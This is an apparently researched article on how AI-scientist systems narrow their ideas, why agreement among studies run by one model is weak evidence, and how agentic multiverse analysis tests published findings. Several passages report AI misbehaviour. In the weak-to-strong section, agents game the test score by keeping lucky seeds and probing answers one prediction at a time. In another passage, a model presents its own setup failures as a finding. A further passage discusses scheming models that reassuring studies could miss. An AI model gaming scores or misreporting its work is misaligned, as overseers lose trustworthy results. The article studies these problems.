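| One model | Dropping 184 eyes at a boundary | Wu and colleagues | 7 of 9 runs with the model's own plan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
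| One model | Including a variable that the plan excluded | Wu and colleagues | 8 of 8 completed runs with the researchers' plan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| One model | Not testing the Cox model's main assumption | Wu and colleagues | 17 of 17 completed runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| One model | Mishandling a file path | Cui and Alexander | 40 of 40 runs with separate prompts | Gemini Flash 3, one of six models |
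| One project | Using NumPy's older random-number tool | *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* | 484 of 484 programs | Model-written programs from one project |

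## How do AI-scientist systems behave when they run their own experiments?

A model that analyzes a given dataset makes its choices once. An *AI-scientist system*, which uses language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write up results with little human input, makes choices again and again, and each result affects the next one. Most systems repeat five steps:

1. Propose one or more ideas.
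2. Write code that carries them out.
3. Run the code, usually within a time limit.
4. Score the result.
5. Decide whether to refine an idea, repair it, drop it or start a new one.

Some systems choose an idea before writing any code. Others propose successive changes to a working program, as *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes. Both kinds can start with varied ideas but end up testing only a few.

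### Where the loop loses variety

*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification* points out that the variety of the first proposals limits everything that follows. Systems that run the whole research loop seem to start with cautious ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* tested their proposal stages separately and found that they produced the most feasible ideas of any method compared. The ideas from one of these systems, The AI Scientist, were also the least original when it ran on GPT-5.4. Combining frameworks would not fully solve this, because *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), a comparison across twelve fields, found that even ideas from different frameworks were more similar to each other than human papers were.

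A system can also list a good idea and never test it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes runs in which two models tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Every run cut the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, and this change accounted for most of the roughly 23% improvement. Both models also considered training on smaller images first, the idea behind Claude Fable's record on the task, but neither tried it in these runs. A diversity measure would count that idea only if it were based on brainstormed lists rather than experiments.

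Writing the code filters out more ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the code for ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one task, only 42% of the ideas produced a valid result, compared with 84% when Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas. Half of the workable ideas were therefore lost for reasons unrelated to their merit.

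Scoring and selection then narrow the range of ideas again. A *greedy* program always develops the version with the highest score so far, so it passes over a promising idea whose code has a bug in favor of a mediocre one whose code runs.

### Variety and medals on MLE-bench

The largest study of the variety of ideas in AI systems that run their own experiments is *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). It covered about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench by agents based on six models. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

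Each run began with up to five draft solutions. The researchers recorded which type of model each draft planned to train, such as decision trees or a neural network for images, and calculated the entropy of each agent's choices. Entropy ranged from roughly 2.5 to 4.5 bits, equivalent to using between 6 and 23 types equally often. It correlated positively with the number of medals an agent won (*r* = 0.57) and more strongly with the agent's average normalized score (*r* = 0.72).

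Five drafts can have an entropy of at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so these values must combine drafts from many competitions. An agent could therefore get a high value by using image networks for images and decision trees for tables, even if its five drafts for each competition were all alike. To avoid this problem, types can be counted within each competition. By this count, the three stronger models planned an average of 3.5 different types in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones planned 2.8. But the stronger models may be able to use more techniques and also write better code, so the variety may not be the cause of their success.

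The program that runs a language model also affects how varied its drafts are. When OpenAI's o3 ran in a program called AIDE, two types of machine-learning model made up 70% of the drafts. When it ran in another program, AIRA, the four most common types made up 68%.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing the prompt for agents running on DeepSeek R1. The usual prompt includes the agent's earlier drafts, along with instructions to vary its solutions and to write simple drafts before complex ones. The researchers replaced those two instructions with one to produce ideas similar to the earlier drafts. The agents attempted 22 competitions ten times each, using either a greedy search or a *tree search* that also returns to less explored branches.

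| | Greedy, usual prompt | Greedy, similar ideas | Tree search, usual prompt | Tree search, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that won a medal | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Attempts with a valid entry | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |

The altered prompt reduced the variety in agents' plans. The share of competitions in which an agent planned at most two types of model rose from about 40% to 70%.

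About half of the lost medals came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with the altered prompt repeatedly tried to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the usual prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having alternatives to approaches the agents could not implement successfully. The other 20 competitions account for a loss of only about four percentage points. The altered prompt also removed the request for complex solutions, which may itself have affected the results.

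A further test in the same study suggests that the usual level of variety was already enough. The researchers removed all three of the prompt's aids to variety, including the view of earlier drafts, but did not ask for similar ideas. At the recommended temperature, the greedy agents won medals in 45% of attempts, about the same as with the aids. The rate stayed between 44 and 46% as the temperature varied from 0.05 to 2. The study doesn't report how varied these drafts were, so the aids may have added variety without improving performance, or they may have added little variety. The experiment supports the claim that forcing an agent to repeat itself harms performance, which is narrower than Audran-Reiss and colleagues' conclusion that more diversity improves it.

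### Parallel agents and their starting points

Running several agents at once might seem to guarantee variety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested this with teams of nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

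$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is 0.5 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70%, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods on data about which chat answers people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, but they shared a forum for findings and a store of code.

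Each agent in the team that reached 0.97 started from a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a companion post, gives two examples: using tools that examine a model's internal workings, and changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine agents received no such directions and soon settled on similar ideas. Its final score was almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

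To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of these families across the agents active at each moment. The maximum for nine agents is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The team without directions quickly concentrated on a few families, especially *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The other team kept exploring a wider range.

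Variety may not explain the whole difference in scores, because people chose the directions and some may have been good hints. Giving all nine agents the same one of these directions would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also compared only one team with one other team. The published uncertainty bands come from resampling individual agents, but agents that read one another's findings are not independent. The bands therefore understate how differently another team might behave. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same point about proposals from collaborating agents, which result from a shared history.

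Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas before the work began, but many of them again involved self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance without removing it. The agents also wasted effort on ideas that sounded good but failed, and they would have abandoned these ideas earlier if they had been free to change course. A fixed workflow hurt as well. These observations come from trial runs during development, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of the two teams.

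Several methods worked well. The researchers describe five in detail, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93 and range from training on the clearest examples first to estimating when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong. A team that settles early on self-training may never find the others.

The 0.97 needs some caution, because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the test score each time. Some repeatedly kept the luckiest random seed, and some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems,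 but the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance.

Testing on small models may narrow the range of methods. Wen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in their experiment because the models were too limited, but might work on larger models.

### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

A system that has access to its results can use them in two ways. *Evolutionary search* puts successful ideas into the next prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself, so that ideas with above-average scores become more likely. Si, who also led the 2024 count of distinct ideas, tried both with colleagues.

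The first task was to train a small language model as fast as possible to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. The second was to improve the training of a model that solves mathematical problems. Software turned every idea into code and ran it.

The search began with a batch of 50 or 80 new ideas. In the next batch, half of the ideas combined or varied earlier ones that had beaten the starting program. For the other half, the model received a random selection of earlier ideas and an instruction to propose something completely different. The share of combinations and variations then grew from batch to batch.

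| Task | Starting program | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematical problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford class given the same mathematics assignment and from a public competition in fast training. In a GPT-5 test on the language-model task with up to 240 ideas, the search also beat the best of an equal number of ideas sampled without feedback.

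Narrowing sometimes helped. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler training formula worked better than the standard one. It used this formula in every later batch and reached 69.4% by its third batch, mostly by adjusting settings, but then stopped improving. Claude Opus 4.5 devoted 96% of its ideas to changing the algorithm and reached at most 61.6%. On the language-model task, however, Opus 4.5 kept improving and found the best solution in its last batch. Concentrating on an early discovery is therefore a good strategy only if the discovery is good enough, which the system can't determine when it makes the choice.

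During reinforcement learning with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, the average score rose on both tasks, but the best score in each batch showed no upward trend. On the language-model task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 samples at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. One replaced a component that keeps the network's internal values on a common scale with a similar one, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model.

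The scoring rule helps to explain this collapse. A working idea earned 1 divided by its *loss*, a measure of prediction error, and an idea whose code failed earned 0. The starting program had a loss of 3.255, worth 0.307. The best solution from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, worth 0.318, only 3.6% more. If a trivial change always works and matches the starting program, an idea as good as the best solution has a higher expected score only if its code works more than

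$$\frac{0.307}{0.318} \approx 96.5\%$$

of the time. Few ambitious ideas are that reliable, so the rule rewards caution. Ideas with longer reasoning behind them did fail more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter as training went on.

The average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but this could have happened without any idea improving. If every working idea had only matched the starting program, the rise would mean that the share of ideas that worked had grown from 63% to 80%. Si and colleagues report this rise as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are reciprocals of average scores that include zeros for failed code, so they partly measure how often the code failed.

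The researchers tried penalizing similar ideas, rewarding length and showing the model its earlier results. They saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped these trials early.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), it raised the average score of a small Qwen model's ideas on 51 unfamiliar MLE-bench tasks from 53.2 to 58.4, and the best of three attempts from 56.6 to 63.1. The training used 1,000 different situations drawn from ten tasks, whereas Qwen3-30B saw a single prompt for each task. A plausible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a model can keep using two safe ideas for one prompt, but those ideas are unlikely to suit 1,000 situations. The best of three attempts is also weaker evidence about rare successes than the best of 128.

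Si and colleagues used Claude and GPT-5 for evolutionary search but a smaller model for reinforcement learning, and that model already tended to generate the two simple ideas before training. Their results therefore don't prove that evolutionary search is better than reinforcement learning in general.

### Reused ideas and first attempts

Recent models still have trouble with open-ended research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

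An earlier round of the same tests suggests that models have more difficulty with the later steps of the research loop than with proposing ideas. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who looked at the failed runs would probably have raised the limit and started again.

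Existing work can also limit the ideas agents try. Prime Intellect, a company that tests agents on speeding up language-model training, suspects that its earlier agents had few new ideas because they concentrated on solutions that others had already submitted. But agents also struggle when they haven't seen a human solution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

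How long a system runs affects which model looks best. In a test that the company Bespoke Labs ran and described in *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, OpenAI's Astra led for most of the time, but Anthropic's Fable overtook it near the end, so a shorter test would have favored Astra.

### When is one excellent result enough?

A system that tends to produce similar ideas can still achieve an exceptional best result. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According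 to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so we can't tell from the proof what Claude would have tried alone or how varied its attempts were.

The reason is that success depends on how often a model produces the right idea, which a measure of spread does not capture. Suppose a model tries the same failing approach 99% of the time and a working one 1% of the time. Its entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is

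$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Another model spreads its attempts evenly over 100 approaches, none of which works. Its entropy is 6.6 bits and it never succeeds.

Spread in the quality of results is different because it directly improves the best of many attempts. If one system's results average 50 points with a standard deviation of 2, another's average 45 with a standard deviation of 5, and both follow a bell curve, the expected best results are as follows.

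| Number of attempts | Average 50, standard deviation 2 | Average 45, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 57.5 |

The more erratic system overtakes the steadier one at about 13 attempts. GPT-5's ideas in the evolutionary search followed this pattern. On the language-model task, its changes to settings had an average loss of 3.254 and a best of 3.195. Its changes to the algorithm had a much worse average, 3.894, but a better best, 3.170. Part of that lead comes from having more chances, because GPT-5 tried over five times as many algorithm changes as settings changes.

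Picking the best attempt works only if someone can recognize it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a thousand failed attempts take time but do not make the successful one less certain. An experimental score, however, includes luck. If 100 methods are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of one point, the winner will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. The search's 0.6-point lead over the best Stanford student is small enough to be luck of this kind. A fresh dataset provides a better test. For example, the scores of the agents' weak-to-strong methods dropped on coding.

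The number of attempts people can afford to make matters just as much. A laboratory that can run only one clinical trial should care more about the average quality of a model's proposals than about their variety. Variety still matters across a field, even if each laboratory runs only one trial. Everyone can use a proof that one team finds, but if a hundred laboratories ask the same model what to test and most get the same suggestion, they will spend all their budgets testing only a few ideas.

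## How much does agreement among studies run by one model show?

If a hundred laboratories put the same question to one model and get the same answer, their agreement is strong evidence only if the studies' errors are mostly independent, because independent errors tend to cancel. Studies run by one model share its training and analytic defaults, so they also share some errors, and even a modest overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of repetition.

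### What correlated errors cost

Suppose *n* studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all *n* variances and all *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

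More studies shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². An average of independent studies would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent studies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.1, 100 studies are equivalent to about 9.2 independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 3.3, and a million more would add almost nothing because the equivalent number of independent studies can't exceed 1/ρ.

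A researcher can't detect this problem from the spread of the results. The expected variance among the studies is σ²(1 − ρ), so a higher correlation makes the results look more precise. With ρ = 0.3, a researcher who treated the 100 studies as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.084σ for their average. The true standard error is 0.554σ, more than six times as large.

A shared bias *b*, which pushes every study in the same direction, adds a further term to the average squared error:

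$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

More repetitions do not reduce *b*². On a single question, a shared bias and the common part of correlated errors look the same, because both move all the studies together. They differ only across questions, because the common errors change direction from one question to the next while the bias does not. Measuring ρ therefore requires many questions with known answers.

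### A simulated field of research

Bao and colleagues used these terms to simulate a field that adopts AI as a fast instrument with correlated errors. In Bao and colleagues' model, study *i* of question *j* reports

$$\hat{\theta}_{i,j} = \theta_j + B_j + \varepsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the true effect size, $B_j$ is the shared bias and $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ is the study's error, which is correlated with those of other studies. The bias combines a blind spot from shared methods with distortion from unreported null findings. The only benefit of moving from no AI to full automation is that the number of studies per question rises from 3 to 30. The move also raises the error correlation from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of null findings that go unreported from 90% to 98%, and the blind-spot bias to 0.10.

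The field's knowledge, defined as 1 minus its mean squared error, is 0.47 at full automation when null findings go unreported and 0.76 when researchers report all of them. Missing null findings distort estimates of small effects the most. The published average is too high by 0.77 standard deviations of a single study's error when the true effect is zero, and by 0.05 when the true effect is two standard deviations.

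The simulation illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate its size. With σ = 1, the higher score follows directly from the inputs:

$$1 - \left(0.10^2 + 0.20 + \frac{0.80}{30}\right) = 0.76$$

The assumed correlation accounts for 0.20 of the 0.24 lost. If it were 0.5, full automation would score only 0.47 even with every null finding reported. Under the same formulas, research without AI scores about 0.49 when null findings are missing and 0.66 when all are reported, if such research has no blind spot. Under these assumptions, full automation is slightly worse than no AI in the first case and clearly better in the second. Bao and colleagues found that the best share of AI use is between none and full automation, and is lower in mature fields, where additional studies add little.

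### Measured correlations

No one seems to have measured ρ for complete analyses by AI agents. The most direct measurement for repeated answers comes from *Fermi questions*, which ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%.

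Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, so the samples were independent draws around the same wrong answer. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but barely changed the shared error. Agreement that agents reach by discussion, or by imitation as in Gao and Xiao's finance experiment, therefore adds little evidence.

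Researchers have also measured correlations between different models:

- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no events.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate.
- *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product labels.
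- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six AI reviewing systems found.

The last column of the table applies the formula to fifty studies.

| Task | Source | Compared | Correlation | Fifty are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi questions | Fortuna and Bertalanič | Answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fermi questions | Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
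| Forecasts | Spiro | Models from three companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Product labels | *SynthAVE* | Judges in one model family | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Product labels | *SynthAVE* | Judges in different families | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | Kohli | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Planted errors | *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Six reviewing systems | 0.2 to 0.54 | 4.6 to 1.8 |

These numbers apply only loosely to research. The Fermi models were small and had to guess from memory, while an AI analyst has data that can correct a bad guess. On the other hand, all analyses of one dataset share its sampling error, in addition to any shared defaults. The forecasting figure is partly an artifact of how Spiro defines error, as the predicted probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors merely because they face the same unpredictable events.

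Results also depend heavily on the task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents' results varied between tasks and between repeated runs. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, differences between tasks accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation, depending on the model.

Finding planted errors is the closest of these tasks to research, and it has the lowest correlations. But the study of that task compared different systems, and repeated runs of one system are probably more strongly correlated. Even with a correlation of 0.2, any number of agreeing studies would provide no more evidence than five independent ones.

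Agreement is still informative. In Kohli's panel, individual judges were right about 68% of the time, but their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right in 99.99% of unanimous verdicts.

### Fifty alignment studies with one judge

AI systems already run studies of how to make models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes such studies and cautions that the benchmarks and automated audits used to score them are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

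In a hypothetical case, one model runs fifty studies of a training method meant to make other models less harmful. Each study trains a different model and collects 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after. All fifty use the same prompt format and the same judge model, which scores each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). They all count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. In every study, the misaligned share falls from about 30% to 10%. The pooled estimate is a fall of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of half a point.

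Now suppose the scores behind this result are as follows.

| Judge's score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 28 | 20% | 0% |
| 32 | 0% | 20% |
| 80 | 70% | 70% |

The misaligned share would be the same before and after training with a threshold of 20 (10%) or 40 (30%). The reported improvement comes from a four-point shift that happens to cross the threshold, and fifty more studies with the same threshold would reproduce it.

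The agreement shows that the fall is not an accident of sampling or peculiar to one trained model, so another laboratory that followed the same procedure should expect the same result. But it can't show that the answers became less harmful, because the training might only have taught the models a style that this judge prefers. It also can't show whether the method works with other prompt formats, such as long conversations, or how large the improvement would be by another standard.

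Human researchers studying *emergent misalignment* have converged on similar defaults. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies still use the scoring method of the first paper on the subject. For instance, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) copies its judge prompts from an earlier study and uses the established threshold of 30.

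The wording of a prompt can change a study's results substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model twelve differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of six models under every wording, but the order of some models in the middle often changed. Agreement among studies that used the same wording would therefore be much stronger evidence of a large difference than of a small difference or an absolute rate. Zhang's study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording is most accurate.

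Sometimes a default turns out to be harmless. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recalculated its results from 509,453 stored scores with thresholds from 20 to 40. At every threshold, misalignment fell in more than 96% of its 75 training runs, so the choice of threshold does not explain the fall. However, the judge model stayed the same throughout, and the most harmful answers decreased less than the others.

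In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about the same problem in decisions about whether to release a model. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten depend on one unexamined assumption, treating them as independent makes the model look much safer than it is.

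A shared assumption can greatly weaken the evidence from papers that agree. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.002%. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and every paper would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, that probability is about 19%. With fifty reassuring papers it rises to 49%, because working tests would almost certainly have produced some false alarms by then, so perfect agreement can be a sign that the tests do not work.

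Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but no measurements. Though they note that errors in human research are also correlated, they expect more correlation when the researchers are copies of one model.

### The case for common defaults

Shared methods also make results easier to compare. When every study uses a different judge and threshold, nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the training or the measurement. Domingues and colleagues make this complaint about research on emergent misalignment and propose a new common standard to replace the old one.

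The correlation that makes averages less informative also makes comparisons more precise. If two studies have errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their results is

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If the errors in two results have equal variance and a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the variance of the difference between the results is a tenth of what it would be with independent errors. A judge that rates every answer ten points too low still gives the right difference between the average scores of two training methods.

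Common defaults can also prevent careless mistakes. The usual scoring method for emergent misalignment ignores incoherent answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge might otherwise give gibberish a low alignment score, making a model seem more misaligned whenever its writing got worse. Researchers who adopt the method avoid this error without having to discover it themselves. In the finance comparison, GPT-5.2 always chose the same trend model, which avoided a method with a known bias.

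A known flaw in a shared method can be easier to correct than fifty different flaws. If researchers have kept the judge's scores, they can apply a new threshold to all the studies at once. However, when Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to recalibrate their models' estimates, they removed the overall bias but not the errors specific to each question.

These advantages depend on the shared error being the same for everything being compared. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that the error differs between models when one model acts as the judge and its answers are used as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company, because they made the same mistakes as the judge. A judge with this flaw could favor one training method over another in all fifty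 of the hypothetical alignment studies.

Uniform defaults therefore help most when researchers have checked the method against known answers and want to compare conditions that it treats alike. They hide a conclusion's dependence on the method when other defensible choices would change the conclusion and no study has tried them. Fifty studies that make the same choices test for this no better than one does, but a single study with a different judge or threshold could begin to test it.

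## How can researchers expose and widen a model's choices?

Researchers have to notice that a study's judge or threshold was a choice before they can rerun the study with a different one. They can find such choices by running many analyses and looking for where they differ. They can also have a model list the options at each decision point before it analyzes anything.

Bertran and colleagues sampled nearly 5,000 analyses, and the pilot in *When AI Analysts Disagree* sampled 150. In 150 independent runs, an option the model chooses 2% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing, but one it chooses 0.1% of the time has a 14% chance. Most runs repeat the same few options, and researchers still have to identify the choices in each script. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 on model calls to do this for 223 analyses.

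A list can include options that a model would almost never take unprompted. Similarly, asking for several ideas at once produced more varied ideas than asking for one at a time. No one seems to have compared a model's list of options with its unprompted choices on the same dataset, so we don't know how many more options a list would include.

The two methods also weight the options differently. Suppose that 90% of analysts choose the same one of two options, and that a claim holds only with that option. The claim is then supported by 90% of a sample of analyses, but by only 50% of a grid that contains every combination of options once. The sample estimates what analysts would report, and the grid shows how much the claim depends on the choice. Neither number is the probability that the claim is true, and the grid's number depends on how finely the list divides the options. Adding a third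 option that closely resembles the popular one would raise the grid's number from 50% to 67%.

### Agentic multiverse analysis

After their pilot agents had kept rediscovering the same forks, Gao and Xiao switched to listing. Their method, *agentic multiverse analysis*, takes a published paper with its data and code and tests how far the main conclusion depends on the authors' choices. Separate agents do the work in order:

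1. A configuration agent records the main claim and the estimates to reproduce. A person checks this record before the run starts.
2. A reproduction agent recomputes the published estimates, and the run stops if they don't match.
3. A brainstorming agent lists every plausible option at each fork, including options it suspects are wrong.
4. A validation agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option tests the same claim as the paper, suits the study's design and does not duplicate another option. The agent then combines the options at the four to eight most important forks into a grid of 100 to 250 specifications and holds the other forks fixed. It also chooses the significance test before any agent has estimated an alternative.
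5. An implementation agent writes and runs the code for the whole grid.
6. A review agent checks that code against the list and recomputes three estimates. Serious errors go back to the implementation agent.
7. Two more agents look up what the authors wrote about the most important forks and assemble a report from the computed results.

Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten unnamed papers from a leading management journal. The brainstorming agents proposed 1,857 options, of which the validation agents rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The reviews found five errors that would have made results untrustworthy and 41 other major errors. In one case, an agent had labeled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomization test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers. The median cost per paper was $56 and the median working time was 3.2 hours, whereas the pilot's three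 stages had cost $1,558 for a single dataset.

The method summarizes each grid with three measures. The *sign-consistency rate* is the share of specifications whose estimate has the published sign. The *survival rate* is the share that also has *p* < 0.05 under the chosen test. The *invalidation rate* belongs to a single fork. If $S_o$ is the survival rate among specifications that use option *o*, it is

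$$\max_o S_o - \min_o S_o$$

In Paper A, the survival rate is 58% with the published definition of the outcome but only 2% with a different one. The gap of 56 percentage points is the invalidation rate for that fork. A reader who accepts the conclusion therefore also has to accept the published definition. The overall survival rate of 30% would not show this dependence.

| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival | Highest invalidation rate (points) |
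|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 56 |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 26 |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 19 |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 31 |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | 15 |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | none survive |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | 67 |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | 35 |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 35 |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | none survive |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 36 |
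| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 93 |

Across the 1,755 estimates, effects usually kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes survival as ranging from unanimous to zero, but the highest survival rate in its results is 78%, and only the sign-consistency rate reaches 100%. Gao and Xiao did not draw the papers as one random sample, so the rates are weak evidence about the journal as a whole.

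A low survival rate can have very different causes. Paper C computed standard errors as if smaller units had received the treatment independently, but the treatment applied to whole areas. Correcting this raised the *p*-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, while the typical estimate remained at least as large as the published one. The problem in Paper E is deeper, because its published effect comes entirely from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment. Without those comparisons, most estimates have the opposite sign.

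A fairly high survival rate can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications survived, but 90 of those also showed an "effect" before the treatment, which suggests that the groups already differed. This problem shows up in the invalidation rate. Of the 96 specifications that compared different units, 90 survived, while only one of the 96 that compared the same unit over time did.

The choice of significance test can matter more than everything in the grid. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, the survival rate for Paper D's first outcome was 0% instead of 78%, because the model judged that no test is informative with so few treated units. Paper H's rate was 38% instead of 0%, because the model preferred a different test. One agent's judgment can therefore determine a paper's result, even though many agents contributed to the analysis.

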